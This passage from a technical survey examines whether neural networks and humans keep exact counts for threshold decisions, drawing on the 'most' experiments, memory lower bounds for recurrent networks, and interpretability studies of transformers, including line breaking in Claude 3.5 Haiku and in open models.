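where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The fitted value of w was between 0.30 and 0.33 for these three layouts. With w = 0.3, the model gives 62% accuracy for 8 dots against 7 and 93% for 10 against 5. As in the example with noise added to the count, errors are most common near the limit, although here the noise also grows with the numbers.

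People did much better when each colour had its own column, a layout in which the longer column always had more items. Pietroski and colleagues think participants were comparing the lengths of the columns, because their precision was close to that of people judging which of two lines is longer.

A follow-up experiment tested whether 200 milliseconds was too short for pairing. In it, 24 other people saw scattered pairs and had to report the colour of the unpaired dots. They were more accurate than the people who had judged "most", with a w of 0.11 instead of 0.33. So people could use the pairs when the task called for it, but didn't when asked about "most". The experiments left open whether people compare the approximate magnitudes directly or first turn them into estimated whole numbers.

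The displays were too brief for counting, so the results show how people decide when they can't count. They may decide differently with more time. The researchers also wanted to infer what "most" means, and a later paper, *Seeing What You Mean, Mostly*, argues that the word involves the concepts of number and subtraction. In *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, Register, Mollica and Piantadosi argue against inferring the word's meaning from how people check sentences containing it, because people change their method depending on the context. This dispute doesn't affect the finding that people can make many majority judgements correctly from approximate magnitudes.

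Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, adapted the experiment for FiLM, a neural network that answers questions about images. They trained it on about 100,000 images of coloured shapes, each with five captions to judge true or false. One version was trained on captions with many kinds of quantity, such as "exactly two squares are yellow", and the other was trained only on captions with "more than half" or "less than half". The two versions reached 98.9% and 99.4% accuracy, respectively, on images like those in training.

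The test images were harder, with only two kinds of object in more evenly balanced numbers. The objects were placed at random, in pairs, or with each kind on its own side. With random placement and no correction for the area the objects covered, the version trained on all captions was 100% accurate at a ratio of 1:2, 94% at 4:5 and 85% at 7:8. When each kind was on its own side, accuracy at 7:8 fell to 72%. The network reached 75% accuracy at a ratio of roughly 9:10 for random and paired placement and 6:7 for separated objects, close to the 7:8 often reported for adults. The pattern continued in images with up to 21 objects, although the training images had no more than 15.

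Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, cite evidence that people sometimes take "most" to mean significantly more than half. That reading could make correct judgements look like errors when the numbers are close. The problem doesn't arise for the network, whose captions said "more than half". In the human experiment, people accepted "most" for 10 yellow dots and 9 blue ones in 94% of the relevant trials with separate columns, so they don't seem to have required a larger margin.

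Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that the network developed something like the human sense of approximate number and didn't learn to count explicitly. The gradual decline in accuracy supports this. Almost balanced images were rare in training, which probably contributed to the decline, but they argue that if this were the whole cause, the decline would have been more sudden, and steeper for the version that had seen fewer "half" captions. They also claim that a network with a fixed sequence of steps can't count precisely. This is too strong as a general statement, because a single neuron with 15 equal weights can count 15 marks in one step if each mark already has its own input, although finding the objects in an image is a separate problem.

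The experiments measured only the network's answers. A network that computed exact totals in one layer and compared them imprecisely in the next would also make most of its mistakes on nearly balanced images. The results are good evidence that this network's decisions behave like comparisons of approximate magnitudes, but only measurements of its activations could show whether an earlier layer represents an exact count.

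## When a correct decision does require the count

The networks in the previous section could do without an exact count partly because they received all the items at once and the limit was fixed in advance. If either condition is missing, a network may have to keep the exact count, or a large part of it. Each proof works by finding two counts that give the same answer now but could give different answers later.

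### Reading one item at a time

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads one item at a time and carries forward only its state, a list of numbers of fixed length. Suppose it has to decide whether at least k items are marked, without knowing how many items are still to come. Take two partial inputs, the first with i marked items and the second with j, where i < j < k. If both leave the network in the same state, it will give the same answer for both after any further items. But if k − j more marked items follow each input, the second has k marked items and the answer should be yes, while the first has i + k − j, which is less than k, and the answer should be no. The two partial inputs therefore need different states.

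The counts from 0 to k − 1 thus need k separate states. Counts of k or more need another state, because an input that ends with such a count passes, and one that ends with a lower count does not. They can all share one state because no later item can change the answer once the count reaches k. A correct one-pass decider therefore needs at least k + 1 states, and k + 1 are enough. These states record a capped count, which equals the exact count below k and stays at k after that. A network may have more states, but no state can represent two values of the capped count.

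One number can hold a capped count if it starts at 8, drops by 1 for each marked item, and passes through ReLU so that it never falls below 0. It then equals the number of marks still needed, which is 5 after 3 marks and 0 after 8, 11 or 15.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, start from the fact that B bits of memory allow at most 2^B states. The nine states for "at least 8" therefore need 4 bits, since 3 bits allow only eight. An exact count from 0 to 15 also fits into 4 bits, so capping the count saves no memory here, but for 1,000 items the exact count needs 10 bits and the capped count still needs 4. Other decisions need far more memory. Zubić and colleagues use the same kind of proof to show that a network needs at least 2^n states to read two strings of n bits and decide whether they are equal.

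### When the length is known

The proof assumes that enough marked items can still arrive. If the network can rely on every input having 15 items, it doesn't need to keep all counts distinct. After m items, a count of 8 or more has already met the threshold, and a count below m − 7 can no longer reach 8. Every count in between needs its own state.

| Items read | Possible counts so far | Counts that can share a state | States needed |
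|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0–7 | None | 8 |
| 8 | 0–8 | None | 9 |
| 10 | 0–10 | 0–2, and 8–10 | 7 |
| 12 | 0–12 | 0–4, and 8–12 | 5 |
| 14 | 0–14 | 0–6, and 8–14 | 3 |
| 15 | 0–15 | 0–7, and 8–15 | 2 |

Up to the eighth item, the network has to hold the exact number of marks so far. By the end it needs only the decision, so it never has to hold the exact count for all 15 items.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind using two imagined people, Alice and Bob. Alice runs the network on the first part of an input and sends its state to Bob, who runs it on the rest and gets the answer. The state must therefore have at least as many bits as the shortest message that would always let Bob answer correctly. If Alice has the first eight of the 15 items, she needs nine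 different messages. The bound holds even if the network updates its state by a different rule at each position.

The capped count is the smallest sufficient state, but it isn't always the easiest to maintain. Zubić and colleagues study a type of recurrent network that updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a vector, both determined by the current item. Such a network can keep an uncapped count in a single number by adding 1 for each mark. A capped count has to increase from 0 to 8 in steps of one and then stay at 8. They show that a single layer needs at least B − 1 numbers to represent a chain of B states that ends this way, so nine states need at least eight numbers. Without ReLU or a similar function in the update, an exact count can therefore be simpler to keep than the capped count, which is all the task requires.

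### Looking back at earlier items

At the last position, a transformer's attention can reach all 15 items directly, so the model doesn't have to fit the past into a state of fixed size, and no earlier position needs to hold a partial count. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that averaging the items with equal attention weights, the method already described for majorities, works for any fixed limit. With 15 items, the average still determines the exact count, but the task doesn't require the transformer to represent that count, since the detectors for groups of eight items work without it.

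One can also describe a transformer as a recurrent network with a growing state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) treats its stored activations as a matrix with no fixed limit on its rows, and *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) attributes the transformer's very large number of possible states to a hidden state of variable length. On this view the state-counting proof still applies, but it constrains the model little, because the stored items determine the count just as the raw input does. The constraint becomes significant if engineers limit the number of rows to save memory, because when old items are dropped, whatever remains has to include the capped count.

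### Limits that arrive late or vary

Suppose a recurrent network reads 15 items and then a limit k, which can be any number from 1 to 15. For any two counts i < j, the correct answer is no for i and yes for j when k = j. The network must therefore have a different state for each of the 16 possible counts when it finishes the items, which is an exact count representation. If the only possible limits are 5 and 10, it needs to distinguish only three groups of counts, 0–4, 5–9 and 10–15.

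If the limit k comes before the marks, the network doesn't have to keep the count. It can start the countdown described above at k and subtract 1 for each mark. A remaining value of 3 could mean five marks with a limit of 8 or one mark with a limit of 4, so no readout of this value alone can recover the count.

Bhattamishra and colleagues analyse a harder task with the same order of inputs. The network reads N symbols, then a position, and has to output the symbol at that position. A recurrent network needs at least N bits of state, because the position could be that of any symbol. For 15 marks, that is 15 bits, compared with 4 for the count. A one-layer transformer can do the task with activations whose length grows only with the logarithm of N, because it can attend to the right symbol once it has the position.

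The requirement applies to any system, recurrent or not, in which one part has to summarise the items before the limit is available. For example, a mail system might scan each message once and pass a summary to several rules, each with its own minimum number of banned words. The summary has to distinguish any two counts that some rule treats differently. The limit also varies in line breaking, because the line width differs from text to text.

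A capped count also fails if later input can lower the count. Suppose a new symbol cancels one earlier mark. Counts of 9 and 12 both pass "at least 8", but three cancellations reduce them to 6 and 9, and only 9 passes. Some number of cancellations will separate any two different counts above the threshold, so a one-pass network has to keep the exact count, however high it goes.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built a small LSTM by hand for a task of this type, deciding whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s. Its only counter goes up with each *a* and down with each *b*. Because the strings can be any length, no finite set of states is enough for all of them. But the counter holds the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s, not the number of *a*s itself, so it has the same value after five *a*s and three *b*s as after two *a*s.

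### Several limits at once

If a network correctly answers "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 15" about the same items, its answers form a thermometer code, so its output represents the exact count. A single score also represents the exact count if moving its cut-off gives a correct classifier for every limit, because inputs with different counts must then have different scores.

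"Exactly k" combines two limits, because the count must be at least k but not at least k + 1. For "exactly 8", the network has to distinguish only three groups of counts (0–7, 8 and 9–15). But no single weighted sum of the 15 items with a fixed cut-off can make this decision.

To see why, suppose the sum reached a cut-off t for every input with eight marks and stayed below t for all others. Let W be the total of the 15 weights. The average sum over all inputs with c marks is cW/15, because each item is marked in c/15 of them. The average for eight marks, 8W/15, lies halfway between 7W/15 and 9W/15. Both of those are below t, so 8W/15 is too. At least one input with eight marks must therefore have a sum below t, which contradicts the assumption. The same proof works for every count except 0 and 15, which have a neighbour on only one side.

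This result concerns one sum and one fixed cut-off. A probe with a separate sum for each count can still identify every count by comparing the sums. If x is the number of marks, the largest of the 16 sums cx − c²/2, for c from 0 to 15, is the one with c = x.

*Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (Ribeiro, Ilic and Sousa, 2026) describes a circuit for genetic studies, which need the actual number of people with a given combination of variants. The circuit converts the outputs of threshold units into a signal from one unit that represents the exact count. For 15 items, the first layer has 15 units, and unit j switches on if at least j items are marked. In the second layer, unit j receives a positive signal from first-layer unit j and negative signals from all higher-numbered first-layer units. If eight items are marked, first-layer units 1 to 8 switch on. Only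 unit 8 switches on in the second layer, because units 1 to 7 also receive negative signals and units 9 to 15 receive no positive signal. A final layer of four units encodes the count in binary.

Hao uses a simpler conversion in an LSTM that tracks nested brackets. Unit j computes "at least j" minus "at least j + 1", which is 1 when the count is exactly j and 0 otherwise. One subtraction is enough because, in a thermometer code, if the unit for "at least j + 1" is off, all higher units are off too.

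Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, uses the same identity to compare two kinds of counter machine. Both are finite automata that have integer counters and take one step per input symbol. The general machine can check only whether a counter is zero. A threshold counter machine can check whether a counter is at most some number m, as an idealised LSTM can. Merrill proves that the two kinds recognise the same sets of strings. The threshold machine can detect zero because a counter is zero when it is at most 0 but not at most −1.

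For the other direction, Merrill splits the count into whole groups, which a counter tracks, and a remainder, which the automaton's state holds. The published proof uses groups of m, which gives the wrong answer when the count equals m, but groups of m + 1 fix this. For "at least 8", each group then has eight marks, so 13 becomes one group and a remainder of 5, and the answer is yes if there is at least one whole group. The two parts together still give the exact count, but the group counter alone has the same value for 8 and 13.

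### Two networks for one task

These proofs set a minimum for what a network must store, and a network can store much more. Hao built two LSTMs that decide whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc* as a subsequence, meaning that the two letters appear in that order but not necessarily side by side. One network has seven counters. Four count how often each letter has occurred, and three count the *b*s, *c*s and *d*s that have completed one of these patterns. After "aaabbc", the first four counters stand at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the last three at 2, 1 and 0. The network outputs yes if any of the last three is above zero.

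The other network simulates a finite automaton, with one unit for each combination of the automaton's state and the latest letter. This is enough because the answer depends on which letters have occurred and in what order, but not on how often. The two networks give the same answer for every string, although only one of them counts.

Hao also applied five methods that estimate how much each letter contributed to the output, and they gave very different results for the two networks. For the automaton network, three of the methods attributed the network's answer to the last letter alone.

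### Allowing some errors

The lower bounds in this section assume that the network is right on every possible input. Allowing a single error can lower the number of states it needs. After eight of the 15 items, the counts 0 and 1 lead to different answers only if all seven remaining items are marked. If its update rule can vary with position, a network that treats 0 as 1 at this point needs only eight states, which fit into 3 bits. It gives a wrong answer on one of the 32,768 possible inputs, eight unmarked items followed by seven marked ones. If test inputs are sampled so that all counts are equally likely, this input comes up about once in 103,000 trials. A test on 10,000 inputs sampled this way would miss the error about nine times out of ten, so a perfect score can't establish that the network distinguishes all nine counts.

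Much cruder summaries also do well. Suppose that after eight items the network keeps only one bit, recording whether at least four were marked, and then continues counting from 5 if so and from 3 if not. With all counts equally likely, this network is right about 95.8% of the time, and about 87% of its mistakes occur at counts of 7 or 8, much as with approximate magnitudes.

In Hao's LSTM counter for *a*s and *b*s, a gate multiplies the stored count at each step by a number that should be almost exactly 1. With gates at 0.982, a letter read 20 steps earlier contributes only about 70% as much as the latest one, so the counter no longer holds the exact lead. It still gave the right answer for 90.1% of 1,000 test strings, compared with 100% for gates at 0.999.

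Accepting imprecise outputs is a different kind of tolerance, and it may not reduce the memory a network needs at all. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves that a one-pass network that averages a few items the input points to needs memory proportional to the length of the input, even if its outputs only have to be approximately right. Suppose a threshold classifier's score has to be within 0.4 of 1 when the answer is yes and within 0.4 of 0 when it is no. If this holds for every input, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a perfect classifier, so the network needs just as many states as before.

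The requirement also depends on which inputs can occur. If the last seven items never include more than three marks, any count below 5 after eight items always leads to a no. The network can then merge the counts from 0 to 4, so five states are enough at that point instead of nine.

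## What trained networks keep of the count

Training does not force a network to use the smallest sufficient state or any of the constructions in the last two sections. Researchers have to examine a trained network's internals to find out what it keeps of the count. They have done this in detail for a small parenthesis classifier, for transformers that compute majorities, and for a commercial language model that breaks text into lines.

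### Balanced parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if its parentheses pair up, each opening one with a later closing one. Researchers trained a small transformer to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers, each with two attention heads that run in parallel, and it labels 99.99% of random strings correctly.

A programmer could solve this task with a counter. Reading from right to left, the program adds 1 for each closing parenthesis and subtracts 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the counter ends at 0 and never drops below 0 on the way. According to the researchers' account, the network does something similar with proportions. For each position it computes the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string, and then applies two tests:

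- an equality test, which passes if the share for the whole string is exactly 0.5
- a threshold test, which passes if the share is at most 0.5 from every position onwards

For "())(", the shares from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The string passes the equality test, but the share of 1 at the last position fails the threshold test, so the string is unbalanced.

One head in the first layer supplies the shares. At an opening parenthesis, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. The values it collects from opening and closing parentheses point in almost exactly opposite directions, so its output is approximately

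(2p − 1) · v,

where p is the share and v is a fixed list of numbers. The output is close to zero when p is 0.5. The blocks of neurons that follow check each position against the limit, and a head in the last layer looks for positions that fail. Two other heads read the result of the equality test at the first position, where they also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

The strings vary in length, so the share of opening parentheses does not determine the count. Testing whether the share equals 0.5 requires a cut-off on each side of 0.5, for the reason given earlier for "exactly 8".

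The researchers tested their account by swapping activations between inputs. If a head matters only because it carries the result of the equality test, its outputs for any two strings with the same result should be interchangeable. They made such swaps at random and measured the loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers. On their scale, 100% means the swaps did no harm, and 0% means the network did as badly as it would if scored against shuffled labels.

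| Claim tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads report the equality test and one reports the threshold test | 88% |
| The same, and the first two also check the first parenthesis | 93% |
| The equality test gets its information from the first-layer head | 88% |
| The threshold test works position by position | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected formula for the share | 84% |
| The whole account together | 72% |

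The 72% makes the account look better than it is, because the scale starts from very poor performance. The loss after all the swaps was 1.22. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The researchers replied that the network is extremely confident, so a few wrong answers raise its loss a lot, and that their method detects even small faults in an account. For the equality test alone, the account looks better when measured by accuracy. With swaps based on a detailed version of that part of the account, the network was right on 87% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

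The evidence for the first-layer head is weaker than it appears from the 88% figure. When the researchers replaced its output on this path with its output for a random string, they still recovered 84%. The four-point difference is statistically significant and fits the claim that later layers need only the result of the test. The swaps could exchange a string with 30% opening parentheses for one with 70%, since both fail the test.

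The table uses a corrected formula because the head's attention leaks slightly to earlier positions, so the stored number mixes the shares of opening parentheses before and after each position. This number is inexact but adequate for the decision. In a string that passes the equality test, exactly half of the parentheses are opening ones, so their share can exceed one half in the later part only if it is below one half in the earlier part. The mixture gives the later part enough weight to fall on the correct side of 0.5. In strings that fail the equality test, the mixture can fall on the wrong side, but those strings are unbalanced anyway.

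All these tests used random strings. The training data also included strings designed to be difficult, and the network performs worse on those, so the account may not describe how the network handles them.

### Majority in a one-layer transformer

The textbook way for a transformer to detect a majority is to give every item the same attention weight and answer yes if the average is above 0.5. In 2026 a researcher trained very small transformers on the task to see whether they would learn this solution. Each had one attention head, no information about position and no feed-forward layer. The model averaged the attention outputs over all positions and applied a threshold.

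In the smallest version, each symbol, 0 or 1, corresponds to a single number, and two scores describe the attention step, one between equal symbols and one between different symbols. In the textbook solution the scores are equal, so their difference Δ is 0. In all ten training runs, the scores ended near +0.55 for equal symbols and −0.55 for different ones, so Δ was about 1.10. Each symbol therefore attended about three times as strongly to equal symbols as to different ones. Training on strings of 11 symbols was enough for perfect accuracy on strings of 301.

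What such a network keeps of the count follows from the scores. Let p be the share of ones and r = e^Δ the factor by which attention favours equal symbols. The average over all positions then depends on

A = p · rp / (rp + 1 − p) + (1 − p) · p / (p + r(1 − p)).

The first term comes from positions that hold a one and the second from positions that hold a zero. If r is 1, A equals p. If r is 3, A still rises with every additional one and equals 0.5 when p does, but it rises faster in the middle and more slowly at the ends. For 15 items, A is 0.458 with 7 marks and 0.542 with 8, a difference of 0.083 instead of the textbook 0.067. The values for 0 and 1 mark differ by only 0.033.

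This probably explains why the learned difference was 1.10. The slope of A at p = 0.5 is 1 + 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)², which is largest when r = 3, or Δ = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. For strings of 11 symbols, the values for 5 and 6 ones are furthest apart at Δ ≈ 1.101. Training seems to have separated the values for the two counts that are easiest to confuse and lie on opposite sides of the limit.

For strings of a fixed length, the learned network therefore represents the count exactly. Every count gives a different value of A, although the decision needs only one bit. The network's attention step and average have so few adjustable numbers that it has little means of merging the counts on each side of the limit into one value for each side. A larger network could merge them, so this result doesn't settle whether trained networks keep exact counts in general.

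The researcher also trained networks with "saturated" attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. The textbook solution was designed for this setting. About half of the runs succeeded with few training examples, and about nine in ten did with 10,000 to 30,000. Most of the successful networks again gave the highest scores to positions with the same symbol, so each 1 attended only to 1s and each 0 only to 0s. Averaging over the positions then gives the share of 1s, the same number the textbook solution produces with a different attention pattern.

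Whether training worked depended on the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights. Adam, which adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight, succeeded with the smallest network, while plain gradient descent did no better than chance. The choice of training strings also mattered. Strings of even length can contain as many ones as zeros, and the researcher labelled these ties "no".

| Training strings | Ties | Average accuracy |
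|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | None | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | About 22% | 70.9% |
| Even length, equal numbers of yes and no | None | 95.8% |
| Even length, equal numbers of yes and no | 30% | 54.5% |
| Even length, 35% of one label and 65% of the other | None | 95.8% |

The researcher concluded that ties stop the network from learning the preference for equal symbols. If the test strings were much longer than the training strings, as in the first experiment, the position of the cut-off could instead explain the result. The rule "more than half" works for strings of even length, but with 12 symbols the network has to separate 6/12 from 7/12, and a cut-off halfway between them is 0.542. About 43% of random strings of 301 symbols have a share of ones between 0.5 and 0.542, and this network would get all of them wrong. Its accuracy would be about 57%, even though its attention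 step works and A still determines the count. Without ties, the network has to separate 5/12 from 7/12, which puts the cut-off at 0.5.

### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from ordinary text how to break lines, without special training for the task. Because line width varies between documents, the model can't reduce the count to a single yes-or-no bit as it reads. Its activations represent the number of characters since the last break as a position on a curve in about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out how the model builds and uses this curve, after their early attempts with probes and patching had made little progress.

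The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has no direct access to their characters, but the vector for each token carries information about the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a running estimate. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the last newline, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Different heads make this switch at different points in the line. A head's output corresponds roughly to the number of tokens so far multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

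Each of these heads moves the activation along an almost straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows the curve. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7 characters. The model thus estimates the count from partial information and refines it, unlike an LSTM counter that adds 1 at each step.

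The model then compares the position with the line width. Newline tokens carry the width of the line they end, on a separate curve from the one for position. An attention head computes its matching score by transforming the activations of both tokens and multiplying them together. In certain heads, the transformation rotates one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. These heads attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A count stored as a single number wouldn't allow this, because the product of a position and a width has no peak where the two are close.

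A single head of this kind can leave different counts hard to tell apart. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values over the relevant range. Two dimensions hold 92% of the variation in this estimate of the characters remaining.

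Whether to break the line also depends on the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. Cases where the word is longer than the remaining space therefore fall on one side of a flat boundary, so a weighted sum with a cut-off can identify them. Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text and got an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place where a newline belonged scored higher than a randomly chosen place where it didn't. Some errors arise because the model predicted a different word.

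By this stage the network no longer uses the original count to make the decision. A line with 42 of 50 characters used and one with 72 of 80 used both have 8 left, so a 10-character completion fits in neither.

To test the mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues set the part of the activation that contains the count curve to zero in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random part of the same size. In the replacement test described earlier, replacing only the curve's six dimensions changed the model's answer, as did replacing the estimate of characters remaining. The removal test covered many texts, but the replacement results come from one prompt.

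Gurnee and colleagues also looked for text that would mislead the mechanism. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes, where a line count might sensibly start again. When the researchers put "@@" into the prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a newline, originally 0.79, only moderately. A few, mainly pairs used in code such as ">>" and "}}", reduced it much more, and the reduction tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the pair. The characters on the line were no harder to count, so these failures support the claim that the model's answer follows its internal estimate.

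Gurnee and colleagues left parts of the behaviour unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one width and how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, checked whether each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

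| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (all Gemma-3 sizes) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all GPT-2 sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in how much wrapped text the models were trained on. In every model except GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for at least 93.9% of the variation in the average activation for each count, and the averages formed a smooth curve.

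A model's probe score is a poor guide to how well it breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts little more than half as many newlines. The Gemma-3 models break lines well, although the probe for Gemma-3-4B explains less than half of the variance. The line-breaking test covers only places where a newline belongs, so a model that predicted newlines everywhere would score 100%.

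With a single line width, probes also can't distinguish whether a model represents the count or the characters remaining. If every line is 150 characters wide, the characters remaining are always about 150 minus the count. T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational and did not change any activations to test the effect on newlines.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, made such changes in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models T-Tech had probed. At the fifth layer, they found that the count follows a three-dimensional spiral, turning in two dimensions and rising in the third as the count grows. Removing these three dimensions sharply increased the error in where the model broke lines, while removing three random ones hardly affected it. So Llama, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses something in this part of its activations when breaking lines.

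On lines of up to 300 characters, the original model's line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards correct newlines, reduced the error to 4.6. Training the model only to move its activations closer to an ideal spiral, without rewarding correct newlines, reduced it to 7.3.

Copying only the improved spiral into the original model left the error at 12.9. If inaccurate positions on the spiral had been the main cause of the errors, this should have removed most of them. Training must also have changed other parts of the activation, and copying a different set of directions, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. The three dimensions matter for breaking lines but do not contain all the count information the model uses.

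### Whether training discards the surplus

Keeping a count helps a model predict line breaks. The exact count is not similarly useful to a classifier that sees all 15 items at once and decides only whether there are "at least 8", because that decision requires only one of the count's four bits.

The best-known evidence that training removes surplus information comes from image classifiers. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho reported what they called neural collapse. If training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the last-layer activations for images with the same label move closer to their average. Complete collapse would leave the 15-item classifier with only two last-layer activations, one for yes and one for no, so a count probe there could recover only the decision.

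The usual measure of collapse compares the variation within labels with the variation between them, and it can be close to zero even when the network still encodes the count. Suppose the last layer holds a single number, equal to 0.001 times the count for a no and 1 plus 0.001 times the count for a yes. Only about 0.002% of its variance lies within the labels, but each of the 16 counts gives a different number. Whether such small differences survive depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In bf16, the 16-bit format mentioned earlier, the numbers for the eight yes-counts would round to two values.

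Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the remaining variation contains anything useful. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. A network trained on the five merged labels showed the usual signs of collapse. They then split the activations for each label into two clusters, without using the original classes, and fitted a linear classifier to the clusters. The classifier identified the ten original classes in test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. Plots still showed separate clusters after 1,000 passes through the training data.

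The result depended on the type of network. Two common designs, ResNet and DenseNet, kept the merged classes apart, while an older one, VGG, did not. It also depended on how different the merged classes were. In a similar collection, whose 100 classes were merged into natural groups such as vehicles, bicycles stayed apart from buses but blended with motorcycles, and crabs blended with lobsters. The difference between inputs with 8 and 9 marks is probably more like that between crabs and lobsters than that between aeroplanes and dogs. By analogy, a classifier for "at least 8" might keep 8 apart from 15 but blur 8 with 9, though Yang and colleagues did not test counts.

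In an earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tracked features that a task did not require, from before training to after it. They wrote that researchers disagreed at the time about whether networks compress irrelevant information away or merely ignore it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report one feature of images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fitted linear probes for all the features at several upper layers.

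Much of the information was present before training. In one set of images, each showing a large letter made of copies of a smaller one, probes on an untrained network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights transform an image without necessarily removing the information in it. Training made the feature that the network had to report easier to recover. The other features became harder to recover than in the untrained network, although probes still did better than chance.

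These features were irrelevant to the label, whereas a count determines the label and also carries information that the label doesn't. A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen is closer to that case. When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to recover before training, and sometimes made the other harder to recover than it had been before training. Similarly, if images with more marked items also had more ink, a network might keep the amount of ink and lose much of the count.

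Recurrent networks also encode features they don't need. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) studied networks that had to compare each object with one shown several steps earlier. It reports that when a network received an object, probes could recover both the features it needed for the comparison and those it didn't, though the needed features were more clearly separated.

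The line-breaking models suggest that information can become less accessible from one layer to the next even when the task requires it. Todd and colleagues found that their count probe worked best at the fifth layer and got worse in later ones. Once a model has estimated how close the line is to its limit, later layers have little need to distinguish 20 characters from 60 in a line of 150. They may drop that difference or store it in a form that a single weighted sum can't read. Either could explain the falling probe score.

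Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, tried to make recurrent networks keep fewer distinct states by adding a small network that learned which states were common in training and pulled the main network's state towards them after each item. This should help with parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, because two states are enough, and it did improve accuracy. The researchers also divided the activations into cells and measured how varied the states were. The entropy fell from 4.03 to 3.70, still far above the maximum of 1 for a network with only two states, though the exact figures depend on how finely one divides the activations.

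Lamb and colleagues were unsure whether restricting the states would also help with the majority task. They estimated that for strings of length l, a network has to distinguish about 2l states, one for each possible lead of ones over zeros. They called merging these states "potentially dangerous". They trained networks with ten units on 100 random strings of 11 to 35 symbols and repeated each experiment 100 times. Restricting the states did no measurable harm at any length. It seemed to help on short new strings and on long strings with added noise, and made no difference on long new strings.

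They did not report which states the majority networks merged, so the pull may have tidied the states while leaving every lead distinct. Some merging would also have been harmless. For strings of 15 symbols, the lead runs from −15 to 15, which is 31 values, but a network can cap it at 8 in either direction. A lead of 8 takes at least eight symbols to build up, and the seven or fewer left can't reverse it. Therefore, 17 values are enough to classify every string correctly.

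## What a successful count probe shows

A probe that accurately predicts the count on held-out inputs shows that its type of readout can decode the count from the probed layer and position, to the accuracy the probe reached. The result holds for inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the network computed the count or that later layers use it. In the running example, it doesn't even show that the activation distinguishes all 16 counts.

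### A high score from the decision alone

Suppose an activation holds only the decision bit for "at least 8". The best a regression probe can do is predict the average count for each answer, which is 3.5 for no and 11.5 for yes. The counts from 0 to 15 have a variance of 21.25, and the counts that share an answer have a variance of 5.25, so

R² = 1 − 5.25/21.25 ≈ 0.75.

The probe explains three quarters of the variance in the count, even though the activation is the same for counts of 8 and 15. When its predictions are rounded to whole numbers, only one in eight is correct.

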